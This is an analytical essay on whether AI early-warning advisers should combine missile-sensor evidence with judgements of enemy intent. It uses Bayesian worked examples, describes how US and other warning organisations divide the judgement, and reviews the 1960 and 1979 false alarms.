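# Should AI Warning Systems Combine Sensor Evidence with Judgements of Enemy Intent?

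## What is being separated, and what difference does it make?

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and computers that watches for attacking missiles and passes its findings to military and political leaders. It can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a false negative). *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, describes the hope that AI will reduce both errors, partly because it can process very large amounts of data very quickly.

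Judging a warning takes two kinds of information. Sensor evidence is the instrument readings, weighed by how much more likely they are if an attack is under way than if it is not. Strategic plausibility is how believable an attack is, given the adversary's aims, the political situation and the form the attack seems to take. A radar operator mostly knows about sensor evidence, while a diplomat mostly knows about strategic plausibility. An AI adviser could have access to both, and its designers would have to decide whether it should combine them.

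A warning system can report its assessment in roughly three ways. A fused report gives only the combined probability of attack. A separate report gives the strength of the sensor evidence and either states the prior (the probability of an attack before anyone considers the latest evidence) separately or leaves it to someone else. A layered report shows the evidence, the prior or a range of priors, and the result of combining them.

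Procurement officials already face a version of this choice. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, asked companies for software to track space and missile threats. Its solicitation for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for a system that fuses radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports and issues "confidence-scored alerts". An alert that gave only a score would be a fused report. But DIU also wants transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which suggests a layered one. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) notes that the output should go to other machines as well as to human operators. A program that receives only a score cannot work out how much of it came from sensors and how much from intelligence reports.

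Combining data from different sensors is a smaller step than combining sensor data with judgements of intent. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a tool called Pathfinder at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner also quote US Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The promise does not specify what information that person will see.

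### One alarm, two priors

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is used to combine a prior with new evidence. Edwards (1966) set it out for military warning in a report for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. In that report, probability means a degree of belief. An object that a radar has just picked up is either a missile or a satellite on its way to orbit, so the single case has no frequency, but a commander can still be 10% or 90% sure that it is a missile.

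The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of an attack are its probability divided by the probability that there is none, so a probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4. Then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is none. The posterior is the probability of an attack after combining the prior with the evidence.

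An invented sensor alarms in 99% of attacks and in 1 of every 10,000 attack-free periods, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. If each period is a day, it gives one false alarm about every 27 years, which makes it a very good sensor. If the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or roughly one attack in 270 years, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. When the alarm sounds, multiplying these odds by 9,900 gives posterior odds of about 0.099 to 1, so the probability of an attack is about 9%.

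Counting cases shows why that figure is so low. Ten million days at this prior would contain 100 days of attack, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. The remaining 9,999,900 quiet days would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 99 of 1,099 alarms would be real.

In a severe crisis, the prior might be 1 in 1,000. The same alarm from the same sensor then gives a posterior of about 91%.

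Because the probability of attack depends so heavily on the prior, it helps to calculate the break-even prior, the prior at which the evidence would just bring that probability to a stated threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the posterior odds must be 1, so the prior odds must be 1 to 9,900, a prior of about 1 in 9,900. A separate or layered report can include this figure without anyone committing to a prior. The reader then only has to decide whether the chance of an attack today, before the alarm, was above or below 1 in 9,900, which is still hard but easier than naming the exact chance.

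Leaving out the prior does not make a calculation neutral. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Cassady, 2019) applies Bayes' rule to ordinary radar detection and suggests an "uninformed" prior of 50% for an operator who does not know whether a target is there. If the radar detects 90% of targets and gives false alarms 1% of the time, one detection then means a 98.9% chance of a real target. This prior may be harmless for aircraft near an airfield, but for a nuclear attack it means believing that war today is as likely as not. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the same detection means a less than 0.1% chance of a real attack.

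A better prior may be hard to find. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of US nuclear warning, acknowledges that the evidence behind such probabilities may be thin and the figures "fuzzy", and discusses how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The 99% detection rate is also uncertain, because nobody has observed the sensor during a real nuclear attack. Operators can count false alarms over years of service, but they have to estimate the detection rate from test launches and engineering models.

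A fused report also hides uncertainty about the prior. Suppose an adviser gives equal weight to the two priors in the example, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The adviser should average the priors first, to about 1 in 2,000, and then apply the likelihood ratio, which gives 83%. Averaging the two posteriors, 9% and 91%, would wrongly give 50%, because the alarm is itself a reason to favour the higher prior. A leader who sees only "83%" would not know that the answer was 9% on one reasonable view of the adversary and 91% on another.

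### When a second sensor agrees

A second sensor that also detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 100 has a likelihood ratio of 99. If the two sensors fail independently, their ratios multiply to 980,100. At the lower prior, the posterior rises from 9% to about 91%.

A single alarm produced the same figure in the crisis. A fused report of 91% could therefore mean that two sensors agree on a quiet day, or that one sensor has alarmed when everyone was already nervous. An officer would want to respond differently in each case. In the second, the obvious step is to look for a confirming sensor and ask what the nervousness is based on.

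NORAD did something close to this in practice. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a prior raised by strategic intelligence could take the place of a second sensor. Blair saw the danger that a tense political situation plus one false alarm could be mistaken for a Soviet attack.

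The 91% for two agreeing sensors depends on the fragile assumption that they fail independently. Suppose half of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that triggers both sensors, perhaps an error in shared software. The fault then sets off both sensors on 1 quiet day in 20,000. The other half of the first sensor's false alarms coincide with one from the second only by chance, 1 time in 100, which adds almost nothing. The probability of a double alarm is then about 0.0000505 without an attack, compared with 0.98 during an attack. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 980,100 to about 19,400, and the posterior at the lower prior falls from 91% to about 16%.

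Adding more sensors that share the fault barely helps. The fault sets them all off together on 1 quiet day in 20,000, however many there are, so the chance of a unanimous false alarm never falls below that. The chance of a unanimous alarm in a real attack cannot exceed 1, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20,000, and the posterior at the lower prior cannot exceed 17%. Adding one sensor that the fault cannot affect, with a likelihood ratio of 99, would raise the posterior from 16% to 95%.

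| What the sensors show | Likelihood ratio | Posterior at a prior of 1 in 100,000 | Posterior at a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Break-even prior for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alarms | 9,900 | 9% | 91% | 1 in 9,900 |
| Both alarm, independent failures | 980,100 | 91% | 99.9% | 1 in 980,000 |
| Both alarm, shared fault | about 19,400 | 16% | 95% | 1 in 19,400 |
| First alarms, second stays silent, independent failures | 100 | 0.1% | 9% | 1 in 100 |

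The last row shows that silence is also evidence. If a sensor that catches 99% of attacks shows nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. Silence can also raise the odds. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018), a Bayesian reworking of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time.

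*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models shared faults in several settings, including police line-ups. In its line-up model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether he is guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, each further agreement lowers that probability, because some fallible witnesses should have disagreed by then, so unanimity suggests a biased line-up. Good missile sensors would show little of this decline, since they should all alarm in a real attack, but the possibility of a shared fault would still limit the probability of attack, however many sensors agreed.

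Edwards worried less about dependence between pieces of evidence. He distinguished two reasons why they go together. Sometimes the hypothesis itself links them. If Russia is about to start a war, it may well cancel army leave and recall its diplomats, and an analyst can multiply the two likelihood ratios. In other cases something else links them, and the analyst has to judge each item in the light of the others. This is right, but the shared-fault calculation gives good reason to doubt his further claim that one can often ignore the second kind of dependence with data from technical sensors, such as BMEWS, the US network of missile-warning radars. A fault on 1 day in 20,000 would be easy to overlook in testing, and it is enough to lower the probability from 91% to 16%.

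This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensor types working on different physical principles must confirm a warning. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so few natural causes trigger false alarms in both. Software that merges the two streams before anyone looks at them can reintroduce a common cause of error, because a fault in a model that reads both streams can affect both. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis of Chinese thinking, raises this worry about China's interest in fusing different kinds of sensor data and its optimism about AI's ability to recognise false alarms.

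Edwards argued that a system which takes in data continuously can start from almost any prior, because the incoming information will swamp it, perhaps within five minutes. He excepted priors very close to 0 or 1, and the prior for a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is very close to 0. The evidence may also consist of only one or two alarms, with minutes to act on them. Where a shared fault limits the likelihood ratio to 20,000, even endless agreement among the affected sensors would leave the probability of attack at 17% under one of the two priors and 95% under the other.

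### Using the same doubt twice

A fused report already includes the prior probability of an attack, which a reader can easily miss. For example, an officer might see "probability of attack: 9%" on a quiet day and mark it down because he reasonably believes that the chance of an attack out of the blue is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying odds of 0.099 to 1 by 1 in 100,000 would give him about one in a million. But the system had already applied that prior to reach 9%, so he would be counting it twice, and his estimate would be too low by a factor of about 90,000.

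Double counting can also inflate a warning. In the crisis version of the example, political tension raises the prior a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the system reports 91%. A reader who assumes this figure doesn't yet account for the crisis, and so multiplies the odds by another hundred, gets 99.9%.

Edwards's proposal for a warning system left room for this error. He placed a commander, an expert on enemy intentions, at the end of the chain and let him veto the computer's figure if it was patently absurd given what he knew about the enemy. If the figure already reflects enemy intentions, such a veto applies them again. Edwards seems to have partly seen the problem, because he also suggested treating the commander as one more source of information, which would enter his knowledge once and at the right place. There is still a real case for the veto, because the commander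 may know something that the system does not, and then his correction is new evidence. But to tell whether he is adding evidence or counting it twice, he has to know what went into the figure, and a fused report does not show this.

With a separate report, the risk is that readers will ignore the prior, rather than apply it twice as they might with a fused one. A hurried reader given a likelihood ratio of 9,900 may mistake it for the odds of an attack and conclude that war is 99.99% certain. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect.

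### Plausibility inside the likelihood

Strategic plausibility affects the likelihood ratio as well as the prior, because the ratio's numerator is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack, and that depends on how the adversary would attack. The two designs therefore do not entirely separate the work of strategists, who would assess the prior, from that of engineers, who would assess the likelihood ratio.

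Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts that the Soviet warning system reported five US missiles in the false alarm of 1983. Suppose the sensor in the example also reports five missiles. Suppose too that only 1 attack in 100 would open with about five, since an attacker who expects retaliation has strong reason to send many more, and that half of all false alarms show about five. The probability of this report in an attack drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, and its probability on a quiet day drops from 0.0001 to 0.00005. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9,900 to 198, and the posterior at the lower prior falls from 9% to 0.2%.

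The sensor supplied only the number of missiles, five. That five would be an odd way to start a nuclear war is a strategic judgement, and it affects the likelihood. Plausibility therefore affects both the prior, which is the chance that the adversary attacks at all, and the likelihood, which is the chance that an attack would look like this one. An analyst who lowers the ratio to 198 and then also lowers the prior because "nobody would attack with five missiles" has counted the same consideration twice, though less obviously than the officer with his 9%.

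Edwards knew that estimating the likelihood required this kind of judgement. He thought calculation might be enough to determine whether anything is really there when BMEWS shows 30 low-reliability events and one high-reliability event. But no calculation could determine how probable it was that Russia would have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in the past three days if it planned to attack within the hour. He wanted human experts to estimate likelihoods of the second kind and the computer to do the multiplication.

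Sometimes one belief changes both the prior and the likelihood ratio. Blair found, according to Barrett and colleagues, that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The same outage would normally be treated as a maintenance problem. Suspicion of the enemy therefore raises both the prior probability of an attack and the likelihood ratio assigned to a dead sensor. This is not always a mistake, since sabotage is more likely before an attack than on an ordinary day. But the final probability then depends heavily on that suspicion, and someone who looks only at the final probability would not see how heavily.

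In a separate report, giving 198 as "the sensor evidence" would include a strategic judgement under a technical label, while giving 9,900 would omit the fact that the sensor detected only five missiles. The cleanest solution is probably to report the physical observation with its technical reliability, and to list the judgement about the form of the attack separately, with the name of whoever made it.

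### A launch is not yet an attack

"A missile was launched" and "we are under attack" are different hypotheses. The same alarm can be strong evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second, because countries also test missiles and put satellites into orbit. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context the system may lack.

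Now suppose that harmless launches that the sensor cannot tell from hostile ones occur on 1 day in 100, and that the sensor detects 99% of all launches, with the same 1-in-10,000 rate of alarms when there is no launch. After an alarm, the probability that something was launched is about 99%. But harmless launches now set off the alarm on about 1 attack-free day in 100, so the likelihood ratio for an attack is only 99, and the posterior at the lower prior is about 0.1%. A display showing "99% confidence" would be correct about the launch, but anyone who took it as the probability of an attack would overestimate that probability by a factor of about 1,000.

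The ratio for an attack fell because "no attack" includes days with no launch, days with a satellite launch and days with a missile test, and the chance of an alarm on an attack-free day depends on how common each is. Edwards noted that how one splits up the possibilities is largely arbitrary but still matters in practice. Here, the split determines whether engineers can give a likelihood ratio from sensor data alone. They can for "launch against no launch", but for "attack against no attack" they also need to know how often other countries test rockets and whether anyone announced a launch for this morning.

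### How sure is sure enough?

Whether to act depends on both the probability of attack and the harm each error would cause. If p is the probability of attack, F is the harm of acting when there is no attack, and M is the harm of failing to act when there is one, then acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. This is the case when the odds of an attack exceed F / M, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M).

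If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A government deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons in reply might judge a mistaken launch 99 times worse than failing to launch before the missiles land. The threshold is then 99%, and after a single alarm in the example the break-even prior is about 1 in 100. A needless call to wake more officers for a conference does very little harm. If missing a real attack is 99 times worse than a needless call, the threshold is 1% and the break-even prior is about 1 in 980,000. On a quiet day, with a prior of 1 in 100,000, one alarm therefore justifies the phone call but falls far short of justifying a launch, so no single cut-off between "attack" and "no attack" could serve both decisions.

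Edwards thought this rule, which picks the act with the best average outcome, was the only formal principle worth taking seriously for most risky decisions. Guarding against the worst case, which a critic might prefer given the stakes, does not help much here because each choice has its own worst case: losing the ability to respond to a real attack, or starting a nuclear war over a software error.

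Real decision-makers can also wait for more data. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst chooses at each step between issuing one of several alerts and holding off for more signals. Every alert carries a fixed penalty, whether it proves true or false. A missed alert carries a much larger one if the warning comes too late for the planned response. The value of another few minutes of data therefore depends on how quickly the crisis could develop and how long the response takes. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared response policies ranging from waiting for impact to launching on an assessment of attack, and treated the reliability of the warning information as one factor that should determine the choice.

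Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the leader she serves agree on how bad each outcome would be. That simplification is fair for their purpose, but an AI adviser built on such a model would output an alert level, which would depend on those judgements as well as on the prior probability of an attack. A president who thought a mistaken launch far worse than the designers did could correct for this if the system showed a probability, but could not recover that probability from an alert level of "severe".

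## How do missile-warning organisations divide the judgement today?

A US missile warning goes through several stages before it reaches the President. The people at the first stage judge only whether their instruments are right. Views about the enemy come in later, but it is hard to tell at which stage. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) summarises perhaps the fullest public description, an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Strategic Command may since have replaced the instruction, and other useful accounts date from the 1980s, so these sources are a better guide to how the work is divided than to today's equipment.

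### Two meanings of "warning"

Strategic warning means that someone expects an attack. It comes mostly from intelligence and may arrive days ahead. Tactical warning means that sensors have detected an attack, minutes before the missiles land. In Bayesian terms, strategic warning raises the prior probability of an attack, and tactical warning supplies the evidence that updates it.

Official usage is less consistent. Strategic Command defines strategic warning as notice, probably from intelligence sources, that hostilities "may be imminent". But it also uses "strategic missile warning" for satellites and radars watching for long-range missiles. Herb Lin, who reviewed the analysis for Hayes, pointed out that "imminent" could cover both ideas, although sensor warning concerns minutes and intelligence warning concerns hours or days. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra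 and Reiner, 2025) uses "strategic warning" mainly for detection by sensors. An officer who hears that "we have strategic warning" might therefore think that a satellite has detected a launch, when an analyst has become more worried.

### From the satellite to the President

An infrared satellite usually gives the first sign of a launch. A ground station at Buckley in Colorado turns the satellite data into a report. The crew there sees launches routinely, and Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift. The crew has to distinguish real launches from background such as aurora and solar glare. Strategic Command accepts that it can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero.

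Radars pick up the missile some minutes later and predict where it will land. At Pave Paws, a set of radars used mainly to detect submarine-launched missiles, the operator also passed on "his or her confidence in the validity of the report", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). This confidence was about the radar and its data, so an operator could be certain of having tracked a missile without knowing why it was fired.

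The next job is what Strategic Command calls discrimination, which means separating threatening launches from harmless ones. A launch counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. Analysts sort launches by features such as location and direction, and mostly don't have to judge intent. When the Soviet Union once fired missiles from the Kurile Islands, US officers did not need a theory of Soviet aims to assess the threat. They convened a conference because the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and closed it five minutes later when they had worked out that both missiles would land in Kamchatka.

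*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) lists three levels of conference: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's command centre at the time opened a missile display conference as soon as the sensors reported a launch. NORAD's command director questioned the sensor sites and quickly told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Nearly all of these conferences ended at the first level. Hayes reproduces figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s that show only six threat assessment conferences.

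These records can mislead anyone estimating a false-alarm rate. Marsh criticises an earlier model that counted conferences called to evaluate possible threats as false alarms. NORAD monitored and recorded every launch, including tests it expected from intelligence reports, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a display conference. An apparent rise in false alarms could therefore come from more Soviet testing, better sensors or the changed criteria. A wrong false-alarm rate would distort every posterior probability calculated from it.

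If a launch still looks dangerous, the commander of NORAD formally assesses whether North America is under attack. *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) explains that this assessment goes to both the US president and the Canadian prime minister. Intent probably enters at this stage, if not earlier. The commander's staff correlate the event and pass on "all source information", which could include intelligence about the adversary. Hayes identifies no officer with the separate job of judging intent, and Marsh wrote that intelligence and warning systems had already merged into "one overall system" by 1985. The commander and his staff therefore already seem to combine sensor evidence with judgements of intent, as an AI adviser might.

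*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 30-minute limit for detecting an attack, assessing it, reaching the President, getting his decision and launching US missiles. Planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch, which leaves at most 25 for everything else. The President and his advisers will naturally ask whether an enemy attack makes sense, which risks counting the same evidence twice if the NORAD assessment already rests partly on intelligence about the enemy.

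### What "high confidence" means

The White House receives an alert when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence", according to Falcone and colleagues. No official definition of these levels for missile attack seems to be public. The closest thing to one is NORAD's two-out-of-three rule for satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, which Barrett and colleagues cite from Blair. On that account, the confidence level describes how many kinds of source agree, not a particular probability of attack.

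The US military has published definitions for assessing possible cyber attacks, a related case, and DeGering reproduces them. The head of US Cyber Command must answer "yes", "concern", "no" or "pending". "Yes" means that, in the commander's judgement, a verified attack has occurred, is under way or is imminent. "Concern" means that one may be in progress or imminent, and "pending" means that there is too little information to assess. Missile warning may use a similar scale, but this is a guess based on one phrase, Strategic Command's reference to missile events "assessed as YES".

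The cyber scale's distinction between "pending" and "no" is worth copying. A bare probability loses it, because a low figure could mean that good sensors had found nothing or that nobody had looked yet. The scale is less helpful about intent, because "yes" covers both an attack that someone has observed and one that the commander expects, which mixes tactical with strategic warning.

The confidence required also depends on the warning's purpose. Short-range missiles reach troops overseas quickly, so commanders there have adopted what Strategic Command calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. This is sensible, since taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. In peacetime an operator in this system must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may allow release with one. That saves time, but it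 makes accidental reports more likely when political tension already makes an attack seem more likely to everyone. The overseas system shares satellites with the one that warns of attacks on North America, and Hayes fears that a regional error could spread quickly to the national level.

### What two kinds of sensor can confirm

Dual phenomenology is the main protection against acting on a faulty sensor. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1985 account, nothing significant happened until a second source had verified the satellite's report. The magazine mentions an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence", so the rule allowed action on one source if the attack appeared massive.

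Agreement between two satellites does not satisfy the rule. Strategic Command does want two infrared sensors to view the same rocket plume from different angles, because this "stereo" view helps to locate and identify the missile. But something that looks like a plume in infrared may cause a false detection by both sensors, so a radar is a much better check.

Coverage may be patchier than the rule suggests. Strategic Command rates a sensor type "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. If satellites and radars each covered exactly 75%, their overlap could be as little as 50% of the area.

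Even two working sensors of different types can confirm only that a missile is there. RAND, a US research institute, points to events that satellites and radars could both detect correctly but that could still look like a genuine attack, such as launches from the growing number of countries with ballistic missiles, or a US conventional strike using converted intercontinental missiles. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that only a detonation makes a strike unambiguously nuclear, so its example of using two physical principles pairs an infrared sensor with a nuclear-detonation sensor. That pairing gives much stronger proof, but too late for anyone who wants to launch before the first warhead lands.

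The rule also doesn't help with errors that arise after the two data streams are combined. In 1979 someone loaded a test disk into NORAD's live computers, which produced a false attack warning even though no sensor had failed. Falcone and colleagues worry that hackers could insert a convincing false signal into several systems at once.

Requiring sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. Suppose each of two sensors independently detects 95% of attacks. A system that reports when either one alarms will catch 99.75% of them, while one that waits for both will catch about 90%. Insiders in nuclear-detonation detection call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome", according to a War on the Rocks article. The article also argues that watch officers who do not believe in surprise attacks will look for harmless explanations, as the radar operators' superiors did at Pearl Harbor. A strict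 confirmation rule gives such officers another reason to wait.

### Russia and China

Much less is public about who makes these judgements in Russia. Its doctrine has allowed leaders to consider a first strike in a crisis if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning or command system. A radar failure could then be read as part of an attack, much as Blair found for NORAD. RAND also describes a hypothetical scenario in which falling oil and gas prices leave Russia struggling to maintain its warning system and a northern radar starts to fail reliability tests. This illustrates a real weakness of dual phenomenology, because a country with one unreliable type of sensor must either give up confirmation or accept it from a source it distrusts.

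China now has both infrared satellites and large early-warning radars, so it could require both to agree. Jamestown Foundation judges that it probably does not. Part of the evidence is a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, an emphasis US analysts did not share. Researchers linked to the Chinese military, some of them at a missile test complex, have also published methods for combining data from several sensors to identify a missile. Other Chinese analysts hope that AI will tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

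The objection to fusion is that it can stop the second sensor from serving as an independent check. Suppose a model reads the infrared and radar data together and reports "ballistic missile, high confidence". The officer cannot tell whether each sensor alone would have supported that conclusion, or whether a strong infrared signal outweighed a doubtful radar track. With minutes left, he may well accept the combined verdict. If China ran a separate algorithm for each sensor type and compared the results, the Jamestown Foundation would take that as a sign of dual phenomenology.

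This is a good argument about design, but weaker evidence about what China does. The detection methods that engineers publish don't reveal a government's rules for nuclear launch, which are not published. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that it cannot reach a high-confidence judgement. Fusion can also reduce noise and keep working when one sensor fails, so China could use fused data to track missiles and still require separate verdicts before a nuclear decision. The same concern applies to American plans to merge sensor feeds.

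### What AI does in warning so far

Missile warning has been partly automated since at least 1985, when Marsh described Pave Paws as detecting and tracking objects automatically. As of November 2026, Agahi describes US systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data and assessing the threat.

In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses machine learning to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile, based on its speed, shape and altitude, so that operators can discard false tracks. Agahi reports the development work but not whether the software has entered service. A filter like this stays close to pure sensor evidence, because none of its inputs depends on how hostile Russia seems at the time.

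The DIU project for tracking space and missile threats would go further by reading classified intelligence reports alongside the sensor feeds. DIU also wants the software to attribute events to particular actors and to find "predictive threat behaviors". Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The alerts may go to an analyst who works on each one, to a human supervisor, or into an automated process. These are requirements for a prototype, not a fielded system, and companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond. They cover space and missile threats in general, rather than advice to a president on nuclear use.

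Other uses are still proposals. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help tell warheads from decoys, and to support decisions by combining sensor data with intelligence reports. They think it highly likely that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear-weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. This work is weak evidence about warning systems, because the projects described involve research tasks and evaluating the models.

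Even a model whose only input is sensor data can reflect beliefs about the adversary. There have been too few real launches of the relevant kind to train on, so developers will need simulations, and Falcone and colleagues note that these depend on intelligence about enemy weapons. A system trained mostly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

### What the promises of human control cover

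According to Saltini and colleagues, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising nuclear command systems but that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions, which the Jamestown Foundation interprets as recognition of the need for safeguards.

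Like Strategic Command's "in the loop" promise, both commitments cover who decides to use nuclear weapons, but not how to prepare the advice that person receives. They would allow a report that combines sensor evidence with judgements of intent, or one that keeps the two separate.

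## What happened in the documented false alarms?

People caught every known false alarm of a nuclear attack before anyone launched a weapon, and officials often cite this as a reason to trust human judgement. How people caught these alarms matters for the design of an AI adviser. If they compared instruments, a report of the sensor evidence alone would have been enough, but if they reasoned that the enemy would not attack, or would not attack in this way, they were also relying on strategic plausibility.

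Declassified memos and a Senate report document three American alarms fairly well. No comparable records are public for the Soviet alarm of 1983 or the Russian one of 1995, and much of the detail about those two comes from participants' later accounts.

### October 1960: the Moon over Greenland

The first BMEWS radar site, at Thule in Greenland, had been in service for only a few days when it picked up echoes from the rising Moon on 5 October 1960 and set off an alarm at NORAD. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official Air Force account, gives the alarm level as five, the highest then in use. The radars swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the Moon entered the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one.

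NORAD treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. The computer should have been able to estimate where a real missile would land. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same reason in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. They add that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, also dismissed the alarm.

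This was a weak sensor check because it relied on Thule's own data. No other BMEWS site was open yet, and the first operational infrared satellite was more than ten years away. Thule also lacked its tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms and supply data on impact areas. The missing impact predictions were therefore weaker evidence of a false alarm than they would have been a year later. The slow climb from one beam to the other was another clue, but waiting for it could have used up all the warning time, which planners expected to be only 15 to 37 minutes.

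Ray gives the missing impact predictions as the reason the alert was called off, as do Wainstein and colleagues. In a popular version, retold in Commonplace Facts (2025), the reason was that an attack seemed strategically implausible. NORAD's Roy Slemon asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and called off the alert. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention the question, but it was a good one if he asked it, since the answer would lower anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack.

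The warning's stated certainty is just as hard to establish. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9%, and notes that some accounts describe calm and others near panic. Ray gives only the alarm level. If the warning did include the 99.9% figure, it may have been a reasonable level of certainty that something large was above the horizon, but it was useless for judging whether the Soviet Union was attacking.

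Engineers soon stopped the Moon from triggering alarms, but other objects still caused false reports. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused reports in a single beam, which NORAD staff did not take very seriously. Then satellites and their debris began to cause reports in both beams. Checking whether both beams reported an object had worked well against electrical noise, but it did not help against real objects in orbit, so engineers had to modify the system again.

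### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already in flight. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, which automatically passed it to other command centres.

The most detailed early account is a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brown wrote that within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles on the screen. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning within six minutes of the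 first alarm.

In this case, sensor checks showed that the alarm was false, and some invented figures illustrate how strong such evidence could be. Suppose the false display had the earlier example's likelihood ratio of 9,900, and that satellites and radars would each independently have detected 99% of real attacks. If neither detected anything, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 10,000. This almost exactly cancels the effect of the display, so the probability of an attack returns to about what it was before the alarm. Nobody needs to know that earlier probability to discount the display. The calculation does require that the sensors were working, which Brown's memo covers.

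Judging whether the attack looked plausible might have made things worse. The simulation was supposed to resemble a Soviet attack, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a recognisable attack pattern on the displays. A strategist who expected a nuclear war to begin with a huge salvo would have found this one convincing. The political context may have helped a little. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension with making people sceptical from the beginning. That could be right, but Brown did not mention it, and the sensors that had detected nothing already gave people enough reason to doubt the attack.

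The information that reached senior officials seems to have been much worse. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's national security staff, in which Odom woke Brzezinski one night to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the President would have three to seven minutes to decide, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

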